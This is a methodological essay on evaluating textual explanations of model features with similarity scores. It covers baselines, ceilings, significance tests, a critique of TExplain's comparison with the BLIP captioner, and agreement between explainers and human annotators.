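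The spread of the shuffled scores matters as well as their average. For the first participant, scores shuffled across all voxels averaged 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.199. If these scores were roughly normally distributed, about one in nine mismatched captions would score above 0.246, the average for correct captions, so a good score for a single caption is weak evidence that it describes its voxel.

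When there are no natural categories, researchers can look for near neighbours. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) tests whether language models write unusually similar stories from the same prompt. Its baseline compares one model's story with another model's stories for the three most similar other prompts. *More of the same?* (2026), which looks for recycled content in scientific papers, uses several levels of difficulty: 2,000 unrelated pairs of passages, 1,300 pairs on the same topic and 700 pairs from the same paper. Researchers could do the same with word lists, comparing the list for a kitchen with the lists for a bus, a dining room and another kitchen.

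### How high a score can go

Few pairs of lists reach 1, even when both are good. If an explainer samples its words, even two sets of its own samples will not match perfectly, so researchers can estimate a ceiling by splitting its samples in half. For example, Taghanaki and colleagues' explainer generates 1,000 sentences per image. Researchers can make one word cloud from 500 of them and a second from the other 500, then average the similarity over many random splits. This estimate is slightly low, because 500 sentences give a noisier cloud than 1,000. A very stable captioner could also exceed it by matching the explainer's typical words better than one noisy half matches the other.

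Splitting samples does not account for differences in vocabulary between sources. Two people who describe the same kitchen accurately will choose different words. If several people have captioned each image, the similarity between their captions gives a second ceiling, better suited to comparisons with a captioner.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, provide data on how far below 1 a good cosine can be. They used several methods to make language models write about one of 60 concepts, such as "carrot", in response to general prompts such as "Tell a story". They then used all-mpnet-base-v2 to compute the cosine between the concept's name and each text. A large language model separately rated how well each text incorporated the concept, from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully present).

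| Judge's rating | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.153 |

Texts that fully succeeded had an average cosine of 0.39, so a score well below the maximum of 1 is not necessarily poor. The judge's ratings are reasonably trustworthy, as they exactly matched human ratings in 992 of 1,188 cases. The numbers apply only to comparisons of a single word with a passage of up to 100 tokens, so a study of word lists would need its own ratings.

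The cosine also works much better for averages than for individual texts. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the average cosine and the average rating had a rank correlation of 0.97. But a single text with a cosine of 0.25 is within one standard deviation of the average cosine for both rating 1 and rating 2. The printed examples show why individual scores are unreliable. A sentence about a young rabbit that never mentions carrots scored 0.224. A sensible passage on the carrot as a source of vitamin A scored 0.542, but a text that just repeats "carrots are carrot" scored 0.600. A word list that repeats variants of the category's name could score high in the same way.

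### Rescaling the score

Once the baseline b is known, a common way to make a score s easier to read is

rescaled score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

This formula changes a baseline score to 0 and leaves a score of 1 unchanged. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced it for its own measure and estimated b from a million random pairs of sentences for each language and encoder. Kuncheva's index is the same formula applied to the share of words in common, with b = k/N. The table applies the formula to the kitchen lists, assuming for simplicity that any two unrelated words have a similarity of 0.2.

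| Measure | Raw score | Unrelated lists | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Jaccard | 0.639 | 0.111 | 0.594 |
| Mean matched similarity | 0.780 | 0.200 | 0.725 |
| Cosine of averaged vectors | 0.878 | 0.556 | 0.725 |

The last two measures differed only because of their baselines, so rescaling removes the difference between them. The soft Jaccard score is still lower because it treats partial matches differently, so rescaled scores from different measures are still not interchangeable.

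The formula also cannot change which of two lists scores higher when all pairs share one baseline, and *BERTScore* presents it only as an aid to reading. Any weakness in the baseline carries over to the rescaled score. Random sentences from the web would give a lower b than mismatched word lists in the same format, and so a higher rescaled score. The formula also assumes that a score of 1 is achievable. Replacing 1 in the denominator with a measured ceiling c gives (s − b) / (c − b). If two halves of an explainer's samples had a soft Jaccard of 0.80, the kitchen lists would score 0.77 instead of 0.59. But this version becomes unstable when c is close to b.

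*Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* uses z-scores instead. It subtracts the random texts' average score from the observed score, then divides by the standard deviation of the random texts' scores. Unlike rescaling, this accounts for how much baseline scores vary. However, z-scores have no upper limit, and if a measure hardly varies among random texts, a tiny improvement can produce a large z-score.

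### Significance and intervals

A permutation test checks whether matched lists are more similar than chance would allow. The researcher calculates the average score over all categories, randomly reassigns the second source's lists to categories, and calculates the average again. After B repetitions, the p-value is

p = (number of shuffled averages at least as high as the real one + 1) / (B + 1)

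The added ones count the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so p can never be zero. Matsuyama and colleagues use a version of this formula with 1,000 shuffles of each voxel's responses, then correct for having tested thousands of voxels. The number of categories limits how small p can be. Five categories allow only 120 arrangements, so p cannot fall below 0.008 however similar the lists are, and with three categories it cannot fall below 0.17.

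A small difference can have a small p-value. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) reports average cosines of 0.3009 and 0.2782 for two groups of generated texts, with a permutation p-value of 0.0006. The difference is almost certainly real, but a random text from the higher group would score higher than one from the lower group only 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The researcher should report an interval for the difference between the average score and the baseline, which a bootstrap can provide. The researcher draws as many categories as the original study had, at random with replacement, recalculates this difference, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When a category is drawn twice, its two copies must not count as a mismatched pair, or the baseline will be too high. To compare two explainers, the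 researcher should use the same drawn categories for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their results.

Drawing words instead of categories would make the interval too narrow. An explainer that recognises a kitchen will probably get both "stove" and "sink" right, and one that mistakes it for an office will miss both. The 100 words in twenty categories of five are therefore not independent observations. In the extreme case, where every list is entirely right or entirely wrong, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

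Intervals matter just as much when a study finds no difference. Asjad scrambled the variable names in the input so that the language model could no longer track which value was which, and the improvement in naming changed by only 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to 0.026. Asjad warns that the method could not have detected contributions below 0.056. The result therefore does not show that the scrambled information had no effect.

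### What to report

A reader can interpret a similarity score only if the study states the encoder, the preprocessing, the number of words k, the matching threshold, the baseline, the ceiling and the interval. The study should give the encoder's exact name because, as Tacheny showed, the same cosine can mean very different things in different encoders. It should also describe the baseline as well as give its value, because "chance" could refer to random words, a different category or another image of the same category.

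All of this fits in a few sentences. An invented example might read:

We lemmatised the words, removed stop words and category names, and kept the top five. We embedded them with all-mpnet-base-v2 and greedily paired words with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The mean soft Jaccard over 40 categories was 0.43 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.49, bootstrap over categories). It was 0.06 for lists from different categories, 0.31 for different images of the same category, and 0.70 for two halves of the explainer's own samples.

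From these numbers, readers can work out that 0.25 of the 0.43 comes from getting the category right and only 0.12 from describing the particular image. Publishing the word lists would also let others repeat the calculation with a different encoder or threshold.

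## Comparing an explainer's words with a captioner's

Captioners are a convenient source of reference lists because they can describe any number of images without human effort. Taghanaki and colleagues used the captioner BLIP to test TExplain, their method for turning a model's internal features into a word cloud. The cosine similarity between TExplain's and BLIP's descriptions averaged 0.845 over 26 categories, which they interpret as "indicating that TExplain identifies learned features". But they report no baseline, and BLIP's captions describe the images rather than the features the model learned.

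Taghanaki and colleagues posted four versions of their paper between September 2023 and May 2024. The first, *Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (2023), tested TExplain without comparing its words with a captioner's. The last version includes this comparison but leaves out the results of one of the original experiments.

### The latent-space test

Training changes only TExplain's translator network, which learns to convert a model's features into input from which the language model, here BERT, reproduces the image's caption. When BERT writes the 1,000 sentences for a new feature vector, it samples each word from the most probable candidates that together make up 95% of the probability.

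In most of the experiments, the model under study is an image classifier, but in the comparison with BLIP it is Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Stable Diffusion first builds a latent, a compressed numerical version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

1. The researchers chose a category, such as "kitchen", and took captions for it from COCO, a collection of photographs that people have captioned.
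2. They used each caption as a prompt for 100 images and saved each image's final latent.
3. BLIP captioned the finished images.
4. TExplain described the latents.

They drew one word cloud from each source for kitchens, bathrooms and buses, and judged that the clouds contained similar objects. For all 26 categories, they computed the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings (0.845) and two measures for comparing sentences, ROUGE (40.39 out of 100) and METEOR (38.95). They call 0.845 a cosine distance in the text but a similarity in the table, and their conclusion requires it to be a similarity.

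Taghanaki and colleagues have good reason to use latents. The decoder produces the image from the latent alone, so the latent must contain the information about the objects in the image. If TExplain's words describe the latent correctly, they should match an accurate caption of the image.

For the same reason, the result is hard to apply to classifiers. A classifier only needs to keep whatever separates its classes, so its features may omit much of what a caption mentions. The two models also need different translators, because the classifier, a vision transformer (ViT), produces 577 vectors of 768 numbers for each image, and Stable Diffusion's latents have a different shape. The paper describes only the classifier's translator. A high score for reading latents therefore doesn't show that TExplain reads a classifier's features equally well.

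### What ROUGE and METEOR reward

ROUGE and METEOR count shared words, like the measures for word lists, but were designed for running text. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced four scores that compare a computer-written summary with human-written ones. ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, according to *Understanding ROUGE Scores*, a guide by the software company Galileo. Each of these counts yields a precision, a recall and an F1 score.

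METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005 for machine translation, pairs the words of two texts one to one. Identical words match, and so do words with the same stem and synonyms from WordNet. The original version combines precision P and recall R, with much more weight on recall, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered:

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (c / m)³)

Here m is the number of matched words and c is the number of chunks, which are runs of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts.

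The invented captions "a kitchen with a stove and a sink" and "a street with a bus and a car" have no object in common, but five of the eight words in each match ("a" three times, "with" and "and"), so ROUGE-1 is 5/8, or 0.63. The matches form three chunks, so METEOR is 0.625 × (1 − 0.5 × (3/5)³), or 0.56. The table also gives scores for the two kitchen lists, written out in order of size, and for list A compared with its own reverse.

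| Texts compared | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen caption and street caption | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| kitchen lists A and B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| list A and list A reversed | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The unrelated captions score higher than TExplain and BLIP did. The example shows how much shared phrasing can raise the score of two captions, although real captions vary more in form than these two, and later versions of METEOR give function words less weight. Word lists contain no such phrasing, but a word cloud has no fixed order, and every measure in the table except ROUGE-1 depends on the order in which the researcher writes out the words. METEOR gives the kitchen lists half their ROUGE-1 score because the two shared words, "kitchen" and "sink", are not next to each other.

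Length also affects ROUGE scores. TExplain's sentences have 20 to 30 words, whereas the example captions in *BLIP* (2022) have 10 or 11. A 25-word sentence that contained every word of a ten-word caption would have a ROUGE-1 recall of 1.00 but an F1 of only 0.57. Taghanaki and colleagues don't state which version of ROUGE they used, or how they matched 1,000 sentences with BLIP's captions, so it is unclear whether 40.39 is a good score. All three of their scores also appear to be based on sentences rather than the word clouds that TExplain's users would see.

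### How much is a cosine of 0.845 worth?

Plain BERT gives even random sentences a high average cosine (0.549 in Parupudi's measurements), and two captions are probably closer than that because they share a format. The paper doesn't report a baseline from mismatched categories. If that baseline were 0.7, for example, the rescaling formula would turn 0.845 into (0.845 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or 0.48, about halfway between unrelated and identical descriptions. A baseline of 0.55 would give 0.66, and one of 0.80 would give 0.23.

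The researchers could have measured the baseline with the descriptions they already had, because 26 categories provide 650 mismatched pairs. They could also have used the COCO prompts to measure a ceiling, the similarity between each human-written prompt and BLIP's caption of the resulting image.

### Shared training data

BLIP and TExplain's translator also learned to describe images from largely the same data. Taghanaki and colleagues trained the translator on 14 million examples from COCO, Visual Genome, Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and SBU Captions, and *BLIP* lists the same five collections, also with 14 million images. A larger version of BLIP adds a sixth collection, and Taghanaki and colleagues don't specify which version they used. The texts are not identical, because BLIP's developers added computer-written captions for web images and filtered out poor ones.

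The translator and the captioner also both finished their training on COCO, which supplied the test prompts. BLIP's text component started from BERT, TExplain writes its sentences with BERT, and the cosine similarity uses BERT embeddings.

Two systems with so much in common can produce similar words even if TExplain gets little from the latent. If a latent conveyed only that the scene was a kitchen, the language model could still add "stove", "sink" and "counter", because captions of kitchens often mention them. BLIP would mention them too, because generated images of kitchens usually contain them. Keeping only frequent words would not remove these added words. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend further checks to ensure that the language model's biases don't contribute to the explanation. One check would be to give the language model only the word "kitchen", without the latent, and compare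 its sentences with BLIP's. If the similarity score hardly fell, most of it would come from knowing the category.

The translator seems to convey at least the type of scene, since TExplain's clouds resembled BLIP's for each of the three categories shown. A translator that conveyed nothing would produce much the same cloud for kitchens and buses. The scores don't show how much more than the type of scene the translator conveys.

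### When a good explanation differs from a good caption

Even with a proper baseline and an independent captioner, the comparison would have a deeper problem, because a caption should describe what is in the image, while an explanation should describe what the model uses. For example, when TExplain was applied to ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad categories, the largest word in the cloud for "fish" was "water", ahead of "fish". Taghanaki and colleagues conclude that the classifier probably relies on shortcuts such as water instead of the animal.

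Suppose a classifier recognised fish only by the water around them. The invented lists below describe a photograph of an angler holding up a fish on a boat.

| Source | Words | Jaccard index with the captioner |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner | man, fish, boat, hat, water | |
| Explainer that describes what the classifier uses | water, wave, lake, blue, ripple | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Explainer that describes the photograph | man, fish, boat, hand, water | 4/6 = 0.67 |

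Comparing each explainer's words with a captioner's favours the unfaithful explainer. A better similarity measure would not fix this, because the faithful explainer's list should differ from the caption.

The actual fish cloud doesn't prove that the classifier uses water. Captions of fish photographs often mention water, and a feature vector can contain information that the classifier's final layer doesn't use. The word "man" was also prominent for fish, and Taghanaki and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which may contain many pictures of people showing off their catch. They treat "water" as evidence about the classifier and "man" as evidence about the photographs, but the cloud alone doesn't justify this distinction.

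Later work on textual explanations makes a similar objection to methods that describe an image's overall features. *Towards Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) argues that text generated from image features and the predicted class has limited faithfulness, because the generator has no access to the classifier's decision process. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat". An earlier method explained the label with "cushions", which were prominent in the picture but irrelevant to the decision. The paper's own method, TEXTER, returned "whisker spots", which a captioner would be less likely to mention than the cushions.

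TEXTER finds the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It then uses CLIP to choose the phrases that best fit this image. Yamauchi and colleagues checked the first stage by testing whether the images preserved the information behind the original predictions. For a ViT, top-1 accuracy on the images was only 0.11 when the method used the network's ordinary neurons, and rose to 0.99 when the researchers first separated the features into units that are easier to interpret.

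TEXTER still depends partly on descriptions of the image. It chooses from 130 candidate phrases. A model that receives the image and the predicted class proposes 30 of them, and a language model that describes the class in general proposes the other 100. The classifier's neurons affect which phrases TEXTER selects, but TEXTER can't return a feature that neither model proposed.

### Evidence from changing the images

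One experiment in the 2023 version of the TExplain paper separates explanations from captions more clearly. Taghanaki and colleagues took a set of cat and dog photographs, added red apples to all the cat photographs, and trained a model on the altered set. They tested it on new photographs of cats and dogs, with apples in both. TExplain's word cloud for cats contained "apple", but its cloud for dogs did not. An accurate captioner should mention apples in both cases, so the result suggests that TExplain does more than list what is visible.

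It is less clear that the model should behave this way if it relies on apples. A model that uses apples to recognise cats would probably respond to an apple beside a dog, and might label the dog a cat. The researchers expected the model to ignore these apples because dogs and apples never appeared together in its training data. They show word clouds without counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. The May 2024 version still announces the experiment but doesn't report its result.

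Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Caption-Driven Explainability*, planted a shortcut that made the expected answer clearer. They trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten fives from eights, but coloured all the fives red and all the eights green. They then inserted some of the classifier's internal responses into CLIP and measured how this changed the fit between the images and captions about colour and shape. Colour dominated at first, but shape dominated after they retrained the classifier on grey digits. A caption such as "a red five" couldn't have shown which feature dominated, because it mentions both colour and shape.

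Taghanaki and colleagues also changed images by covering the main object with pieces of the background. For some images, the classifier's label stayed the same, which shows that the background was enough for that prediction. The researchers describe "smoke", "train" and "track", from the steam locomotive word cloud, as shortcuts. The unchanged label is good evidence of a shortcut, but the words are weaker evidence, because a captioner could also have mentioned the smoke and the track, and "train" mostly describes the locomotive itself.

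TExplain's human ratings are closer to the captioner comparison. People saw an image with TExplain's ten most frequent words and counted how many matched the image. In a second experiment, they judged whether the most frequent word was relevant to the classifier's top prediction. TExplain reports that the words usually matched in both experiments and presents this as a test of faithfulness. But the first experiment only replaces BLIP with human judges. The second involves the classifier's output, but if the prediction is correct, a word that describes the image will usually suit the prediction too.

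### Using the words to repair a classifier

The strongest practical evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training images show waterbirds on water and land birds on land. Classifiers tend to rely on the background and fail on combinations such as a waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report accuracy for the worst group as well as average accuracy.

Taghanaki and colleagues ran TExplain on the training images and selected those whose most frequent word was not "bird". They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction, to find and mask the irrelevant area, then trained the classifier further on the masked images. They compared the result with random masking and MaskTune, an earlier method that masks every training image. The table shows accuracy in percent over three runs.

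| Method | Images masked | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 89.8 ± 8.1 | 96.3 ± 2.1 |
| Random masking | 100% | 91.7 ± 2.5 | 96.6 ± 0.9 |
| MaskTune | 100% | 95.2 ± 5.3 | 97.1 ± 0.7 |
| TExplain | 26% | 95.6 ± 2.6 | 97.4 ± 0.2 |

TExplain's lead over MaskTune is only 0.4 points, far smaller than the variation between runs. Its gain of 5.8 points over standard training is also smaller than the ± 8.1 for standard training. The group labelled "worst" is not the worst in this table, since another group had lower average accuracy with all four methods, including 89.5% with standard training, 93.6% with MaskTune and 94.1% with TExplain.

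The first version of the paper reported a larger gain in average worst-group accuracy, from 78.0% to 88.2%. In the three individual runs, it rose from 72.0% to 87.5%, from 76.0% to 85.7%, and from 86.1% to 91.3%. An improvement in all three runs is more convincing than the averages alone. However, the result for standard training differs by almost 12 points between the two versions, which is more than either gain.

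These results suggest that TExplain can select useful images for retraining, but they don't show that its words reveal what the classifier uses. MaskTune did almost as well without a word list, so TExplain's main advantage here may be that it masked about a quarter as many images. A captioner such as BLIP could also select images, by finding photographs whose captions mention water or trees more prominently than the bird. If masking and retraining with BLIP's selection improved the classifier as much as TExplain's did, the benefit would come from describing the photographs, and reading the classifier's features would add nothing.

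## Agreement between explainers and between runs

Two explainers, or two runs of the same explainer, can produce matching outputs that contain the same mistake, or different outputs that are both correct. Agreement between them therefore does not prove that an explanation is right, though it seems to be better evidence than agreement with a captioner, which does not analyse the model itself.

### Repeatability, robustness and agreement

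Repeatability is how similar an explainer's word lists are across runs with the same input and settings. Robustness is how similar they stay when the input changes slightly, for example when someone rewords a document or picks different example images. Agreement between explainers is how similar different methods' lists are for the same model and input.

| Property | What changes | What a low score can reveal | Innocent causes of a low score |
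|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | the explainer's random choices | an unsettled procedure or too few samples | synonyms |
| Robustness | a detail of the input | dependence on irrelevant details | synonyms, or a real change in what the model uses |
| Agreement between explainers | the method | an error in at least one list | synonyms, different questions, or different aspects of one unit |

Low repeatability is the easiest result to interpret. If LIME returns different words on two runs with the same document and classifier, the difference must come from its random deletions, because nothing else has changed. High repeatability is harder to interpret, because an explainer can return the same wrong words every time.

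Low robustness is harder to interpret, because changing the input may also change what the model relies on. Suppose a symptom description contains "vomit" and "heartburn", and either word alone is enough for the classifier's diagnosis. Removing "vomit" leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but a faithful word list should still change. In the rewording attacks on LIME, some of the apparent change also came from counting synonyms as different words.

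Repeatability also gives a rough ceiling for agreement between explainers. If two runs of one explainer score 0.60 against each other and two runs of another score 0.50, a score of 0.50 between the explainers shows little disagreement beyond the ordinary variation between runs. If each explainer scored 0.95 with itself, the same 0.50 would indicate real disagreement. Studies of agreement should therefore report repeatability too.

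### Repeatable lists that are wrong

With topic models, researchers can directly test whether stable word lists are correct, because they can generate texts from topics they choose. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) used ten true topics, each a probability distribution over a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The researchers generated 50 collections of 1,000 documents each from these topics and fitted latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model, to each collection 50 times with different random seeds. They repeated the experiment with five kinds of topic, from completely separate vocabularies to heavily overlapping ones.

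After matching the topics across fits, they compared the top ten words using the Jaccard index and RBO with p = 0.9, and used a third measure to compare the probabilities of all 1,000 words. They summarised each set of scores by the distance of its average and variance from the ideal values of 1 and 0. For example, an average of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and so a variance of 0.01, gives √(0.20² + 0.01²), or 0.20. The variance hardly affects this distance, so the result is close to 1 minus the average similarity.

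The repeated fits were generally more similar to each other than to the true topics. On the full probabilities, this was true for all five kinds of topic. On the top-ten lists, the gap was clear for three kinds and smaller for a fourth, whose topics overlapped only slightly. For the fifth kind, whose topics were completely separate, the lists matched the true topics at least as well as they matched each other.

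The gap probably exists mainly because all 50 fits of a collection use the same documents. Changing the random seed varies the fitting procedure but not the data, so if a word happens to occur too often in those documents, every fit can rank it too high. Comparing fits from different collections would have been a harder test of repeatability.

The simulation may exaggerate the gap in some cases. In its sparsest design, one word typically holds most of a topic's probability, so words near the bottom of the true top ten almost never occur, and no method could rank them reliably. The exception also calls for some caution, because each of the separate topics has 100 equally likely words and its true top ten depends on the tie-breaking rule. Neither problem affects the basic result for the full probabilities.

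Still, repeatability in the simulations usually improved or levelled off near the correct number of topics. On real posts from 20 newsgroups, the top-ten lists were most repeatable when LDA was fitted with about 20 topics. Coherence was a less dependable guide. Magsarjav and colleagues measured it by how strongly a topic's top words tend to occur near each other, and for overlapping topics this score was best with too few topics. A coherent word list can therefore combine topics that are distinct in the texts.

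### How often explainers disagree

A different method might expose a mistake that one explainer repeats on every run. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often LIME and similar methods disagree. It includes interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

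The data scientists mostly looked at the top five to ten features. Twenty-one of them counted different top features as disagreement, 19 counted opposite signs, and 18 counted a different order. Only one thought the weights were comparable across methods. The weights from SHAP, another popular method, divide the predicted probability among the features, but LIME's do not. Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' answers into the top-k measures that Schwarzschild and colleagues later used, such as feature agreement and sign agreement.

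They then applied the measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed across model and data types. In a separate survey, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

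Some of these conflicts are more serious than others. One interviewee described a loan application where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for denial and another counted it as a reason for approval. It is hard to see how both could be right about the same decision unless they define a feature's contribution very differently. Two methods that return different top words are easier to reconcile, because a classifier can use more words than either list has room for.

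### Agreement that comes from a shared source

Agreement between explainers is strong evidence that a label is right only if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two explainers each name the right concept for 60% of neurons and otherwise pick one of 20 wrong concepts at random. If they work independently, they agree on 37% of neurons, and 98% of the labels they agree on are right.

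Now suppose that, for half of the neurons, both explainers return the answer of a shared source, which is also right 60% of the time. Agreement nearly doubles, to 68% of neurons, but it is much weaker evidence that a label is right, because only 70% of the agreed labels are correct.

Explainers can share sources of error. If two explainers use the same fixed vocabulary and it lacks the right word, both may choose the same substitute. CLIP-Dissect and SpLiCE could both inherit CLIP's associations. Two language models trained on similar text may produce the same familiar concept when the evidence is unclear. Even completely different explainers can make the same mistake if they are given the same examples. If every photograph of a fish also shows water, none of them can determine whether a neuron responds to the fish or the water.

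### Changing one part of the pipeline

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, and they often ask a language model to describe a feature from texts that strongly activate it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) changed one part of this procedure at a time, for roughly 250 features from each of two language models, to find out which parts matter.

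The study used four text collections, five random draws of example texts and two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and reworded each finished description three times. It compared the descriptions of each feature by the cosine similarity of their E5-small-v2 embeddings and by BERTScore.

The table gives the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M. The last two columns give intraclass correlations for the descriptions' scores on two tests of how well they predict a feature's activity. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for different features.

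| What changed | Cosine | BERTScore | Reliability of simulation scores | Reliability of detection scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Example texts | 0.892 | 0.874 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Wording only | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call the similarities high, but their comparison lacks a baseline from descriptions of unrelated features. That baseline could be high, because Parupudi found an average similarity of 0.696 between random sentences with the related encoder E5-large. The reworded descriptions should have the same meaning, so their similarity of 0.942 can serve as a ceiling. The agreement of 0.853 between the two explainers would be 63% of the way from baseline to ceiling if the baseline were 0.70, but 37% if it were 0.80.

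The table also shows that changing the explainer altered the descriptions more than changing the examples did. Each draw was a random ten of the 100 texts that activated the feature most, so two draws shared only one text on average. Descriptions that one language model wrote from different draws had a cosine of 0.892, compared with 0.853 for descriptions that two language models wrote from identical texts. The pattern was the same for the larger model, Apertus-8B, with cosines of 0.878 and 0.841. Some of an explainer's consistency therefore seems to come from its own habits. The scores can't separate habits of phrasing from habits of interpretation, and only habits of interpretation would make an explanation misleading.

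Similar descriptions did not guarantee similar test scores. For one feature, the five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, with an average cosine of 0.964, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The detection score was 0.650 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the texts in the test, since the descriptions hardly changed. The averages support this explanation, because the mean simulation score over about 240 features was −0.124 in one draw and 0.522 in another, a far larger difference than sampling noise in individual features should produce.

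They conclude that similarity between descriptions can't replace a direct check on the scores. This is right, and it also means that unstable scores are limited evidence about the words. When the same description passes a test on one draw and fails it on the next, the test may be at fault. Repeatable descriptions don't guarantee good scores either, because the same description could score poorly every time.

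### Consensus among three language models

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between explainers as one of several signals in a tool for checking feature descriptions. The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people code the same interviews and compare their results. Three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, describe 16,384 SAE features from the language model Gemma-2-9b.

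DECODE splits each description into phrases, embeds them, and groups similar phrases into clusters. Every explainer has a total weight of 1, which it divides equally among its phrases, so a long description counts no more than a short one. With N explainers, a cluster k that contains phrases from E_k of them gets the score

S_k = (E_k − 1) / (N − 1) × (total weight of the phrases in cluster k)

The feature's consensus score is the sum of its cluster scores divided by N. It is 1 if all three explainers contribute to every cluster and 0 if no two explainers share a cluster.

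Suppose a feature responds to both cooking terms and legal terms. One explainer writes "cooking terms", another writes "legal terms", and a third writes both. Each cluster contains two explainers and a total weight of 1.5, so its score is 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the consensus is (0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.50. If all three wrote only "cooking terms", the consensus would be 1, although every description would miss half of what the feature responds to.

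Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers may share biases, so they show three test scores beside each description. Two depend on a language model's judgement, and the third uses embeddings. These scores help, but they aren't fully independent of the explainers, because Llama both writes one of the descriptions and judges all of them. The explainers also received different selections of examples, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing but their disagreement harder to interpret.

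In a case study, three researchers used the tool to sort the features into categories such as well explained, badly explained, or without any coherent pattern. Two features show why consensus needs checking:

- For one feature, the explainers' shared phrase was "careful examination of records". An expert who had found no pattern alone went back to the examples with this phrase in mind, found several mismatches, and rejected the explanation.
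- For another, the shared phrase was "missing". An expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches, and rejected the explanation too. On closer inspection, the examples expressed it in other words, such as "citation omitted", and the expert reversed the decision.

The second expert had read the consensus before the examples and later reversed two more decisions of this kind. Kim and colleagues regard this as anchoring and recommend that people look at the examples first, because a judgement made after reading the consensus depends partly on the explainers and is no longer an independent check. The case study doesn't report what proportion of consensus descriptions were correct, so it can't show how much to trust a high consensus score.

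Majority voting among the experts seems to have improved the labels modestly. In 33 cases, at least two experts had labelled the same feature by hand. Voting changed 21 labels in these cases, for a net gain of nine correct ones. This gain is approximate because one of the researchers decided which labels counted as correct after consulting a language model.

### When people describe the features

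People are a more independent source than another language model, though the same evidence can mislead them too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe SAE features from six vision models. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. They wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers collected about 900 descriptions per model, roughly three for each of 300 features.

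Agreement was the average cosine similarity between MPNet sentence embeddings of different people's descriptions of the same feature. A plausibility score used CLIP to compare each description with the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. The table gives each model's median agreement and plausibility, along with its confidence score.

| Vision model | Trained on | Agreement | Plausibility | Confidence |
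|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 0.493 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 0.519 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 0.433 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 0.458 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 0.440 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 0.443 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

The plausibility scores look low because CLIP's cosines between images and texts cover a narrow range, here from 0.13 to 0.35. The average for texts and images from different features was 0.19, so ViT-B's 0.273 is about halfway between chance and the highest score, and SigLIP's 0.253 is 39% of the way. Although CLIP computes the scores and is also one of the models under study, six other encoders gave broadly similar results.

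Agreement has no comparable chance level. If most of a model's features concerned animals, even descriptions of different features would be fairly similar. Colin and colleagues argue that no chance level is needed, because one encoder scores the descriptions for every model, but their control experiment shows that chance can vary between models. They replaced the informative examples with nearly uninformative ones in an earlier kind of test, where people chose between two images. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. Comparing descriptions of different features within each model would provide a baseline.

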